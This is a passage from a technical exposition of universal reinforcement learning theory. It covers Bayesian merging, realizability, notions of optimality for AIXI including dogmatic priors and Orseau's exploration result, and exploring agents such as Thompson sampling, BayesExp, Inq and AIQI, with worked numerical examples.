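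Absolute continuity is also close to necessary for merging. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994 that, apart from a technical condition, a predictor whose beliefs merge with the truth must satisfy it. For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is a number r that no program can compute. The share of heads converges to r with true probability 1, but Solomonoff's prior gives this event probability 0, so its beliefs never merge with the truth. Its predictions of the next toss are still good, because its class contains coins with biases as close to r as one likes. Leike shows that these predictions become accurate in all but a vanishing share of steps.

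### Learning the value of one's own policy

A policy's value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, the discounted and rescaled reward. If two predictors are within 0.01 of each other in total variation, their estimates of the value therefore differ by at most 0.01. Merging then gives on-policy value convergence. With probability 1, when the agent follows π in μ,

V^π_ξ(h) − V^π_μ(h) → 0 as the history h grows

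The agent thus comes to estimate correctly how much reward its own policy will earn from the history it has reached. Hutter proved in 2005 that the error in this estimate vanishes on average over possible histories, and Leike strengthened the result by proving that it vanishes with probability 1.

The whole argument has five steps:

1. μ is in the model class, so w(μ) is positive.
2. ξ therefore gives every history at least a fixed positive share of its true probability.
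3. Any event that ξ considers impossible is therefore impossible in μ.
4. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the forecasts of ξ merge with those of μ.
5. The two values of the agent's policy therefore converge.

Only step 1 uses realizability. If w(μ) is 0, the inequality in step 2 reduces to the fact that probabilities are not negative, and the bound ln(1/w(μ)) is infinite.

Steps 3 to 5 work for any environment that ξ dominates, even one the designer did not list. Suppose the world tosses a fair coin at the start and then behaves forever like one of two candidates, whose prior weights are 0.1 and 0.3. This world may not be in the class, but ξ gives every history at least 0.2 times its true probability, because each candidate's prior weight is at least 0.2 times its true weight of ½. The class can therefore omit the true environment, but only if the mixture of its members still dominates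 that environment.

### What remains when the truth is missing

An agent that is part of its world is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it. For such an agent, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, conclude that the true universe is outside the hypothesis space, which "ruins a number of theoretical guarantees". But the inequality behind those guarantees is true for every candidate ν, and it makes no reference to the source of the data. Taking logarithms gives

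−ln ξ(percepts | actions) ≤ −ln ν(percepts | actions) + ln(1/w(ν))

The log loss of ν is −ln ν(percepts | actions), which is small if ν gave high probabilities to the percepts that occurred. The mixture's log loss is never more than ln(1/w(ν)) above that of any candidate ν. This bound holds for each individual sequence, with no expectation over a true environment. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) stress in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it holds even if an adversary chooses the data. For a 100-bit candidate, the excess is again at most 69 nats in total, so the average excess per step goes to 0.

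The mixture predicts almost as well as the best candidate, but the best candidate may predict badly. Suppose the only candidates in the light game are "match" and "opposite", each with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the red button in fact always gives a reward. The agent always presses red, and the light alternates between red and green. Each red round favours "match" by 9 to 1, and each green round favours "opposite" by the same factor. The posterior returns to ½ after every pair of rounds, so ξ predicts the reward with probability 0.5 in red rounds and 0.18 in green rounds forever.

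| Predictor of the reward | Log loss over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| the true rule | 0 |
| a fair coin | 69.3 |
| "match" | 120.4 |
| "opposite" | 120.4 |
| the mixture of "match" and "opposite" | 120.4 |

The mixture does exactly as well as its best candidate, consistent with the bound, but much worse than a fair-coin predictor. Its predictions never approach the truth, no matter how long the game lasts. Adding the fair-coin predictor to the class with a weight of 0.01 would limit the loss to 69.3 + ln 100, or about 74 nats, though the class would still not be realizable.

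The comparison means more when the class is larger. AIXI's class includes programs that learn, so the comparison covers them too. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) shows how this works for Bayesian models with continuous parameters, under some conditions on computability and smoothness. For each such model, it constructs a single program that reproduces the model's probabilities to within a factor of about 5.2 on every string. Because that program has a fixed weight in Solomonoff's prior, the log loss of the prior exceeds that of the whole model by at most a constant. Ebtekar and colleagues go further and bound the advantage of any rival predictor over Solomonoff's by the information about the data that the rival's code contains.

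Even so, no predictor does well on every sequence. An adversary who knows a predictor's probabilities can always choose the less probable bit, so the predictor's log-loss is at least ln 2 per step. If the predictor is a mixture, its log-loss bound still holds, so no candidate can do much better on this sequence than assigning each bit probability 1/2.

### Three versions of the problem

In *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem*, Ryabko (2010) distinguishes three prediction problems, all for sequences that the predictor cannot influence. In the realizable problem, the predictor must succeed whenever a member of a given class generates the data. In the non-realizable problem, it must succeed whenever some member of the class predicts the data well, even if no member generates them. In the fully agnostic problem, it must do at least as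 well as every member, whatever generates the data.

Ryabko's example is the class of Markov chains. A forecaster may know that the data come from a Markov chain, believe only that some Markov chain would predict them well, or know nothing about the data and want to exploit whatever Markov structure they have.

Whether these problems differ depends on the measure of success. For total variation, Ryabko proves that any solution to one solves the others, because the distance always converges to either 0 or 1. A candidate's predictions about the infinite future either merge with the truth or end up completely wrong, so there are no partial successes for a mixture to match.

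If success means that the average relative entropy per step goes to 0, each problem is strictly harder than the one before. One of Ryabko's examples has a candidate for every infinite sequence of bits. The candidate follows its sequence with growing reliability, but with probability 1 it eventually switches to fair coin flips for good. A fair coin therefore predicts data from any of these candidates well in the long run, which solves the realizable problem. But if the data are one of the sequences itself, that sequence's candidate predicts them well, and no single predictor can predict every sequence well.

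A finite-memory process depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols. A stationary process has statistics that do not change over time, but it may depend on the entire past.

| Problem | All finite-memory processes | All stationary processes |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | solvable | solvable |
| Non-realizable | solvable | unsolvable |
| Fully agnostic | solvable | unsolvable |

Boris Ryabko solved the realizable problem for stationary processes in 1988. Daniel Ryabko later proved that the agnostic problem has no solution and conjectured that the non-realizable problem has none either. *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary…* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2015) confirmed the conjecture.

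These negative results are consistent with the log-loss bound because they concern classes whose members cannot all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A prior can give positive weight to every member of a class only if the members can be numbered this way. Finite-memory processes cannot all be numbered, but those with rational probabilities can, and they approximate the rest closely enough. No numbered set of processes approximates all stationary processes closely enough. AIXI's candidates correspond to programs, which can be numbered, so its mixture meets even the agnostic requirement for its own class.

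This can be enough to make some of an agent's value estimates accurate. Under geometric discounting the effective horizon is bounded, so distant events have little effect on value. Leike proves that if predictions over the next few steps are accurate in all but a vanishing share of steps, the agent's errors about the value of its own policy average out to 0 over time. A class without the true environment can therefore still produce good estimates of that value if one of its candidates predicts accurately enough. If none does, the log-loss bound does not guarantee that the estimates are accurate.

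### The actions not taken

With or without realizability, these results concern percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes. For the agent that never leaves the safe slot machine, the relative entropy and log loss are both 0, and it estimates its own policy's value correctly, however much it undervalues the other arm. Dominance also applies to the untried arm. But if that arm always pays 1, dominance guarantees only that ξ gives this reward a probability of at least 0.08, the prior weight the agent started with.

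## What it means for an agent to be optimal

The agent that always pulls the safe arm predicts its rewards perfectly but may earn only half of what it could. A theory of good agents therefore needs a standard for actions as well as one for predictions. The obvious standard is to achieve the optimal value V∗_μ(h) after every history, which would require the agent to know μ from the start. In the light game, for example, no policy is optimal under both "match" and "opposite".

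Researchers have proposed several weaker standards of optimality. Below, the true environment is always in the model class, so misspecification causes none of the failures.

### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that any policy that is optimal in the mixture ξ is Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well in every environment and better in one, it would have a higher value in ξ, because all the prior weights are positive. This is impossible, since the optimal policy already has the highest possible value in ξ.

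In a small class, this standard rules out some bad policies. Suppose the class contains only "match" and "opposite". Whichever rule is true, a policy that always presses red earns ½ on average in every round, while one that presses red in the first round and then follows the evidence averages ½ in the first round and 0.82 in the second. The first policy is therefore not Pareto optimal.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose a rival does better than policy π in some environment. Then there is a first history after which the two policies take different actions. Some environment in the class produces the percepts of that history regardless of the agent's actions,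 then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival does not do at least as well as π in all of them.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and every policy has one against every rival. A buddy environment only has to store a finite list of percepts and one action, so it is computable even if π is not. It is also a POMDP with finitely many states, so every policy is also Pareto optimal in the class of all such POMDPs. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

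### Bayes optimality and the Legg–Hutter measure

Hutter also proposed a stricter standard, balanced Pareto optimality, which allows gains in some environments to make up for losses in others. A policy meets this standard if no other policy has a higher average value, weighted by the prior. Suppose another policy's value is 0.01 lower than the Bayes-optimal policy's in one environment and no lower in any other. In an environment with a tenth of the first one's prior weight, its value can then be at most 0.1 higher.

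Shane Legg and Hutter arrived at the same average in 2007 from a different direction. They collected definitions of intelligence from many fields and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure turns this into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V^π_ν(start)

The intelligence Υ of a policy π is the average of its values from the first step in each environment, weighted by the prior. This average equals the value of π in the mixture ξ, V^π_ξ(start). A policy therefore has the highest possible intelligence exactly when it is balanced Pareto optimal, and a policy that is optimal in ξ has both properties.

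No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0. AIXI is incomputable, but a computable policy can score almost as highly by storing AIXI's early actions in a table. With γ = 0.99, a table covering the first 459 steps is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score, though it would be far too large to build.

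The score depends heavily on the prior. Suppose AIXI's first action under one prior is to press red. In one environment, pressing red first leads to reward 0 forever, and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. A second prior can give this environment a weight of 0.999 and divide the remaining 0.001 among all the environments in the class in the same proportions as the first prior, so that both priors give every environment positive weight. Measured with the second prior, this AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.999.

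### The dogmatic prior

The example above changes only the measure. Leike and Hutter also changed the agent, by giving AIXI what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes it follow almost any policy one chooses.

Take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. For every candidate ν, construct a twin that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, the twin gives reward 0 and continues to do so forever. The twins are computable if the originals are, so they are already in AIXI's class and only need more weight. Let ρ be the mixture of the twins, with each twin weighted like its original. In Leike's version, the new mixture is

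ξ′ = ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · ρ

For ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from π will cost it all future reward. After a history h in which it has followed π so far, it compares two options:

- If it continues with π, the twins and the originals predict the same rewards, so the value is V^π_ξ(h).
- If it departs, the twins contribute 0 and the originals at most 1, so the value is at most ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε.

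The agent therefore follows π as long as V^π_ξ(h) is above ε. For example, if ε is 0.01, π gives a reward of 0.3 at every step, and a second button would give 1, the agent never presses the second button, because it expects a value of about 0.3 from following π and at most 0.01 from pressing that button.

Experience cannot correct this belief. While the agent follows π, each twin gives every percept the same probability as its original, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 99 to 1. The agent would get evidence against the belief only by departing from π, which the belief keeps it from doing. The agent still predicts well, because the true environment keeps at least a hundredth of its former weight, and so the limit on the total prediction error rises by only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

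The agent departs from π once it expects to earn ε or less by continuing, because it would then lose little by switching. But there are only finitely many histories of any given length, so we can choose an ε smaller than what the agent expects to earn by continuing after any of them. The agent then copies π for as many steps as we like, and discounting makes the rewards after that unimportant. So for some prior, AIXI scores almost as low on the original Legg–Hutter measure as any policy can. Conversely, for every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a prior under which that policy scores almost as high as AIXI.

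A dogma can make an agent follow a bad policy even on a simple task. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogma can hold it to a policy π that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. They note an exception for an agent that cares only about the next reward. When such an agent expects π to guess wrong, it expects a reward close to 0 from following π, so the threat of zero reward for deviating doesn't deter it.

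A second construction, the indifference prior, works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. With two actions, it uses a universal machine that first reads m random bits and swaps the agent's action for the other one in each step where the bit is 1. Since every pattern of swaps is equally likely, the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal in the mixture, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

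### Optimality in the long run

A standard that does not mention the prior has to compare the agent with the truth. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards of this kind, and Leike added a third. All of them concern the gap

V∗_μ(h) − V^π_μ(h)

where h is the history that π itself has produced in μ. The gap is the difference between the best value achievable from this point on and the value the agent will actually get. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if the gap goes to 0 in every environment μ of the class, in one of three senses.

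| Form | What must go to 0 | Errors it allows |
|---|---|---|
| strong | the gap itself, with probability 1 | a gap of 1/t at every step t |
| weak | the average gap over all steps so far, with probability 1 | a gap of ½ at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on |
| in mean | the expected gap at step t | a gap of ½ at step t with probability 1/t |

The strong form implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. A policy that always has a gap of ½ at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no gap at other steps, is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean. A policy is optimal in mean but not weakly optimal if time is divided into blocks that double in length and its gap throughout the kth block is ½ with probability 1/k, independently of the other blocks, and 0 otherwise. Its expected gap goes to 0. But with probability 1, infinitely many blocks have a gap of ½, and each makes up about half of all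 the steps up to its end, so the average gap keeps returning to about ¼ or more.

All three forms compare the agent with the best it can still do. An agent that has entered a trap therefore counts as optimal, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong form in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Their proof uses an environment where the action "up" gives ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", meaning runs that carry a quarter of the remaining discount weight. For γ = 0.99, such a run is 29 steps. A second environment is identical until the policy has stopped making these runs. After that, a long run of "down" makes every further "down" give 1. The policy never makes the run, so it receives the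 same percepts in both environments. In the second, it earns at most ½ when it could get about ¾.

A simpler argument shows that no computable deterministic policy satisfies even the weak form. An environment can run the policy's program and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program chooses.

These proofs assume that the policy's actions can be known in advance, so they do not cover policies that act at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe such a random policy in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. It is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded. Asymptotic optimality is therefore attainable, and unlike Pareto optimality it excludes many policies. Leike concludes that it is the only nontrivial standard for the general problem that does not depend on a prior.

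### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) refuted this and showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in that class. Leike gives a short version of the proof.

In environment μ, the agent can work or explore. Working gives a reward of ½. Exploring gives a reward of 0 for a stretch of steps, after which the agent is back where it started. If the agent starts exploring at step t, the stretch lasts for the effective horizon with ε = 1/t, so the agent's true value at that step is at most 1/t. With γ = 0.99, the stretch lasts 459 steps if it starts at step 100 and 688 steps if it starts at step 1,000.

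Suppose that a Bayes-optimal agent in μ explored infinitely often. This leads to a contradiction:

1. μ is deterministic and predicts every percept with certainty, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ).
2. Working forever is worth ½ in μ and at least 0 in any other candidate. Whenever the agent has a choice, the optimal value in the mixture is therefore at least w(μ)/2.
3. The true value of exploring goes to 0 as t grows.
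4. By on-policy value convergence, the agent's estimate of its own value approaches the true value. At the steps where it explores, its estimate would therefore also have to go to 0, but it can never fall below w(μ)/2.

If w(μ) is 0.01, for example, the agent's estimate is always at least 0.005. From step 1,000 on, the true value of exploring is at most 0.001, so each further exploration would require an overestimate of at least 0.004. Convergence allows only finitely many such overestimates. So at some step t₀ the agent returns to work and never explores again.

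Now let the true environment be ν, which is identical to μ until t₀ but gives a reward of 1 for every exploring action after that. The agent's history is the same as in μ, so the agent keeps working. It earns ½ at every step when it could earn 1, and this gap never shrinks. The agent therefore fails all three forms of asymptotic optimality, even though ν is computable and had positive weight from the start.

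Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The proof uses on-policy value convergence, one of the main guarantees of realizability, to show that the agent fails. An agent that learns how much reward it has lost by exploring has a reason to stop exploring, and once it stops, it cannot notice that the loss from exploring has changed.

This argument works for every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments, while the one based on the dogmatic prior needs a badly chosen machine. But the environment ν depends on the prior, because the change must come after the agent with that prior has stopped exploring. The result therefore shows that each such agent fails in some environment in the class, but not how often or how badly an agent with a sensible prior fails in the environments it is likely to meet.

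Sunehag and Hutter (2012) point out in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that a Bayesian agent can fail even in a finite class of deterministic environments, as the agent that never leaves the safe arm does.

### The self-optimizing theorem

In some classes, Bayes-optimal agents do become optimal. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem of 2002 gives a sufficient condition, which is easy to misread. Let some policy π act in the true environment μ, and let h be the history that π and μ have produced by step t. Suppose there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … such that, with probability 1,

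V∗_ν(h) − V^{πₜ}_ν(h) → 0 for every candidate ν

Then the Bayes-optimal policy π_ξ satisfies, also with probability 1,

V∗_μ(h) − V^{π_ξ}_μ(h) → 0

If, late enough in the history, a single policy πₜ is almost optimal in all the candidate environments, whichever of them is true, then the Bayes-optimal policy also becomes almost optimal in the true one.

The proof rests on one inequality:

w(μ | h) · [V∗_μ(h) − V^{π_ξ}_μ(h)] ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · [V∗_ν(h) − V^{πₜ}_ν(h)]

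The left side is the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in μ, times the posterior weight of μ. It is at most the weighted sum of that policy's gaps in all the candidate environments. Replacing π_ξ by πₜ cannot make the sum smaller, because no policy has a higher value in the mixture than π_ξ. The condition makes the right side go to 0. Since the posterior weight of the true environment μ does not go to 0, the policy's gap in μ must go to 0.

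Both statements are about the history that π produces in μ. If π explores thoroughly, the theorem implies that a Bayesian agent that took over from π would do almost as well as possible. The theorem does not imply that the Bayesian agent would have explored enough by itself. For that, the condition must hold on the Bayesian agent's own history, in every environment of the class. Hutter noted in 2002 that this history is hard to characterize, so in practice one must prove the condition for every possible sequence of past actions.

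Leike writes that the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's 2005 book is not very explicit about where the histories come from. The theorem does not imply that if some policy learns to act optimally on its own history throughout a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy does too, though this is a natural misreading. The agent of Cohen and colleagues learns to act optimally in all computable environments, but by Orseau's result no Bayes-optimal agent does.

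The main class that meets the condition is ergodic MDPs with finitely many states. Hutter calls an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The effective horizon must also grow without limit, as it does if step t has weight 1/t². The policy πₜ can then ignore the history, act at random for a while to estimate how the environment responds, and then follow the policy that is best according to those estimates. This works from any history because no earlier action can have permanently closed off part of the environment. As the horizon grows, the random phase can become longer and still take up a vanishing share of the value.

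Under geometric discounting, the horizon is fixed, so the random phase always takes up the same share of it and the condition fails. A row of slot machines, which is an ergodic MDP with a single state, shows how the choice of discounting matters. The agent that never leaves the safe arm assigns a prior weight of 0.08 to the other arm being better, and it would try that arm at step 22 if step t had weight 1/t².

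Hutter proved a similar result for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps and no discounting. For a finite class of ergodic MDPs, the average reward per step falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times m^(−1/3), so making the lifetime 1,000 times as long reduces the bound by a factor of ten.

The theorem covers agents whose mixture contains only ergodic MDPs. AIXI's mixture also contains environments with traps, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI even if the true environment is an ergodic MDP. A dogmatic prior can still keep AIXI in any loop that earns some reward.

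### The defence of Bayes optimality

One reply to the argument from bad priors is that nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines that define these priors are unnatural, and Leike's thesis measures how far they are from an ordinary reference machine by the length of the interpreters needed to run one on the other.

| Prior | Bits to run its machine on the reference machine | Bits to run the reference machine on its machine |
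|---|---|---|
| indifference | a constant, plus the description of the lifetime m | m |
| dogmatic | a constant, plus the descriptions of π and ε | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the indifference prior requires a machine on which ordinary programs are 1,000 bits longer than on the reference machine. A rule that allows only short interpreters would exclude it. The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 makes ordinary programs only 7 bits longer, and the interpreter in the other direction is short if π is simple. Making an agent copy π for many steps whatever happens may require a far smaller ε, and therefore more bits. But a dogmatic prior in favour of doing nothing could still satisfy a rule that excludes the indifference prior. The comparison therefore shows that the indifference prior is contrived, but doesn't settle whether the dogmatic prior is.

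Training could also remove some dogmas. If a trainer forces the agent to depart from π once, any reward above 0 that follows refutes every twin. This works only if the trainer knows which action to force, and a prior could equally well favour environments that start punishing departures only after training ends. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online discussion of the result, one participant still expected a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors to exist. It may well exist, but no one has specified it, and Orseau's proof would apply to every prior in it.

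The stronger defence is that the results are correct but don't count against the agent. If an agent is 99% sure that pressing a button will make it lose everything, it is right not to press it. The fault is in the belief, and given that belief, the agent expects any other policy to earn less. Similarly, Orseau's agent stops exploring because, given its prior, the chance that exploration has begun to yield more reward is too small to justify the reward it would give up by exploring.

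Other parts of the field also judge agents relative to their own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues, for example, define an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs, whether or not these are correct. A participant in the online discussion suggested that even if there is no single correct prior, there may be "the right prior for me", which designers could try to find and build into an AI.

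The defenders can also point out that asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of steps, a weakness Leike acknowledges. An agent that earns nothing for 1,000 steps and acts perfectly from then on is strongly asymptotically optimal. With γ = 0.99, its value at the start is at most about 0.00004, so someone who discounts at that rate has almost no reason to want it.

This defence works as an account of what an agent should do once it has a prior, but it gives an outsider with different beliefs no reason to expect good results from the agent. Every computable policy is almost Bayes-optimal for some prior, so which policies count as optimal depends entirely on the choice of prior. Hutter meant his claim that AIXI is universally optimal to hold without such a choice, and Leike finds that no nontrivial result of that kind remains.

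## Exploration, traps and agents that learn to act optimally

A Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI can fail to become optimal because it stops exploring too early. Other agents keep exploring, and several of them provably learn to act optimally in every environment of their class. But they lose reward that a Bayes-optimal agent would have collected, and they may eventually try actions that do permanent damage.

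### Why exploration has to be random

An agent has to keep exploring forever to be asymptotically optimal, and short explorations are not enough. Leike describes environments where the agent must repeat an unrewarding action for a whole effective horizon before it can tell whether a better reward has become available.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. The intuition is that whenever such a policy is about to start a long exploration that will find nothing, it is certain to lose a fixed share of its value, so the gap between its value and the optimal value keeps coming back.

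A random policy can keep exploring without this recurring gap. Suppose it starts an exploration at step t with probability 1/t. It explores about 14 times in the first million steps and, with probability 1, never stops for good. But at any late step, the chance that it is about to explore is tiny, so its expected reward stays close to the best possible. Cohen and colleagues call this the key advantage of random policies.

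### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a simple way to explore in bandit problems, which is to draw one hypothesis at random and act as if it were true. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended the method to environments that depend on the whole history. Their agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw an environment ρ from the model class, with probability equal to its posterior weight.
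2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon.
3. Update the posterior and draw again.

The share ε that defines the horizon shrinks towards 0 over time, so the agent plans ever more carefully.

The agent that never leaves the safe slot machine gives a prior weight of 0.08 to the environment where the second machine is better. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a Thompson sampler with the same prior draws a new environment every 44 steps. Each draw has an 8% chance of picking that environment, so on average the sampler first tries the second machine after about 500 steps. If the machine pays 1, the sampler keeps playing it. If it pays 0, the sampler goes without reward for 44 steps, whereas a Bayesian agent that had tried the machine would have left after one.

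Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any class whose members can be numbered, provided that the class contains the true environment μ. The result holds for every discount function. To explain why, Leike sorts the candidates into three groups:

- **Good candidates** have an optimal policy that is also nearly optimal in μ.
- **Overpromising candidates** predict more reward than anyone can get in μ. When the agent draws one and follows its policy, the rewards are disappointing, and this is evidence against the candidate.
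- **Underpromising candidates** predict less reward than the best policy gets in μ. Following their policies may reveal nothing, because μ may behave exactly as they predict along the way. But when the agent draws a good candidate instead, the rewards tend to be better than the underpromising ones predict.

Whenever the bad candidates have substantial weight, the agent therefore has a fair chance of following a policy that provides evidence against them. Since the posterior converges, their weight must go to zero.

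This argument needs μ to have positive prior weight. The agent keeps drawing good candidates because μ is one and its posterior weight does not go to 0. Without μ, there may be no good candidates. Suppose the second arm gives a reward of 1, but every candidate underestimates it as 0 or 0.3, so the safe arm is optimal under all of them. The agent can then draw from the posterior forever without pulling the second arm and seeing the reward that would refute them.

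In random environments the argument is harder to make precise because disappointing rewards may just be bad luck, so the full proof compares probabilities. On the agent's own policy, the candidates that keep weight come to agree with the mixture. If a candidate's weight stays above 0.1, the agent has at least a 0.01 chance of drawing it twice in a row. So if the candidate and the mixture disagree by 0.0001 on the agent's own policy, they disagree by at most 0.01 on the policy that is optimal for that candidate.

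For a drawn environment ρ, this means that the optimal policy for μ does almost as well in ρ as in μ. The optimal policy for ρ does at least as well in ρ as the optimal policy for μ does there. It also does almost as well in μ as in ρ, so it is nearly optimal in μ. The agent never has to identify the true environment, as long as the optimal policies for the remaining candidates work in it.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In one counterexample, working earns ½ per step, while a two-step detour earns nothing but might start leading to a reward of 1 at any time, so the agent has to keep testing it. If the detour leads nowhere, then after the first step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, turning back is worth 0.45 and continuing is worth at most 0.405. The agent continues anyway, because it acts on its sampled environment for a whole horizon. With probability 1, this loss recurs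 infinitely often.

It is unclear whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues say it is, citing the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues, but Leike and colleagues explicitly leave the question open.

This exploration can lose much more reward than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and the first arm gives a reward of 0.999 in all of them. In each candidate, a different one of the other arms gives 1 and the rest give 0. With γ = 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and loses 0.1 over 100 steps. Leike and colleagues estimate that a Thompson sampler loses about 50 because it searches for the perfect arm.

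### Exploring for information, or from optimism

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, adds exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. It normally acts like AIXI. When it expects to learn more than a certain amount over the next effective horizon, it spends that horizon following the policy it expects to learn most from. It measures learning by how much its posterior changes.

The total amount to learn is limited if the prior has finite entropy, a measure of the agent's initial uncertainty. For example, if the entropy is 10 nats and each exploration must be expected to yield at least 0.01 nats of information, the agent explores at most 1,000 times on average over its prior. With a horizon of 459 steps, these explorations take at most 459,000 steps on average, less than 0.5% of a run of 100 million.

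BayesExp's exploration threshold falls towards 0, so it never stops exploring, but the fraction of time it spends exploring tends to 0 if the horizon grows slowly enough. In that case, BayesExp is weakly optimal. Lattimore showed that no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal in all computable environments if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, as it does when step t has weight 1/t².

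BayesExp learns what would happen under every policy, including policies that are not optimal in any candidate environment. Thompson sampling explores only with policies that are optimal in some candidate environment, so it may never learn about parts of the world that could not bring more reward.

Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agents act on the candidate environment that has the highest value. In a deterministic class, such an agent keeps its candidate until a percept contradicts it. If the predicted reward arrives, the agent is doing as well as possible. Otherwise, it can discard a wrong candidate. In random environments, it discards candidates that have become too improbable compared with the others. These agents become optimal in finite classes and in compact ones, where finitely many environments approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. In a random environment, there is a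 small chance that bad luck leads the agent to discard the true environment.

Inq, the strongly optimal agent of Cohen and colleagues, combines a search for information with random choice. It considers "expeditions", which are m-step plans chosen to gain as much information as possible. At each step, it follows a given expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). For a three-step expedition, the maximum is 1/36 per step. Because Inq must choose the expedition again at every step, it completes all three steps with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656.

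This avoids the problem with Thompson sampling, although it looks wasteful. Inq is never committed to an expedition, so its value never drops sharply when one begins. Because the total information is finite, the chance of exploring goes to 0. Every expedition keeps some chance of being completed as long as it is informative, so Inq eventually predicts correctly what any plan of a given length would lead to.

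| Agent | How it explores | Optimality | Conditions besides μ being in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | acts on one drawn environment for a horizon | in mean | none on discounting |
| BayesExp | follows the most informative policy for a horizon | weak | horizon grows more slowly than age |
| Optimistic agent | acts on the most promising candidate | strong, with high probability | finite or compact class |
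| Inq | may take a step of an informative plan at any time | strong | bounded horizon, prior with finite entropy |

Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, because its horizon may grow faster than it can learn about the distant future. Inq is incomputable for that class of environments.

They also tested approximations of three of these agents in simulated grids, where one cell gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed similarly on a 10 × 10 grid, but Thompson sampling did worse than the other two on a 20 × 20 grid. The agents planned only six steps ahead, so a Thompson sampler that sampled a world with a distant reward could not find a plan that reached it and moved at random. The result therefore reflects the short planning horizon as much as the exploration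 rule.

### AIQI: learning to act without a model of the world

All the agents described above use models of their environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, which means the agent learns directly how much reward to expect from each action. Kim and Lee developed AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments.

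For each action, AIQI predicts its own return, the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps. It rounds returns down to one of M levels, so it has a finite number of outcomes to predict. With a small probability τ it chooses an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted return. It does not plan or predict observations.

The agent learns each return after a delay. For example, it only knows the four-step return from step 17 once it has seen the rewards of steps 17 to 20. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors in rotation, where N is at least H, the number of steps in each return. With H = N = 4, the predictor for step 21 learns from the returns at steps 17, 13, 9 and so on, which are all complete by then. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture over rules for predicting returns, rather than over environments.

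The theorem concerns strong asymptotic ε-optimality, which means that, with probability 1, the gap between AIQI's value and the optimal value eventually stays below any number larger than ε. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the conditions allow a random action once in 1,000 steps and require at least 1,000 return levels, returns over 66 steps, and 104 predictors. Some gap remains because AIQI never stops taking random actions.

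The proof has three parts:

1. By the merging argument for Bayesian mixtures, AIQI's predictions of its own returns converge to the truth. Random actions give every short sequence of actions a positive probability, so the predictions also become accurate for plans that AIQI would not normally follow.
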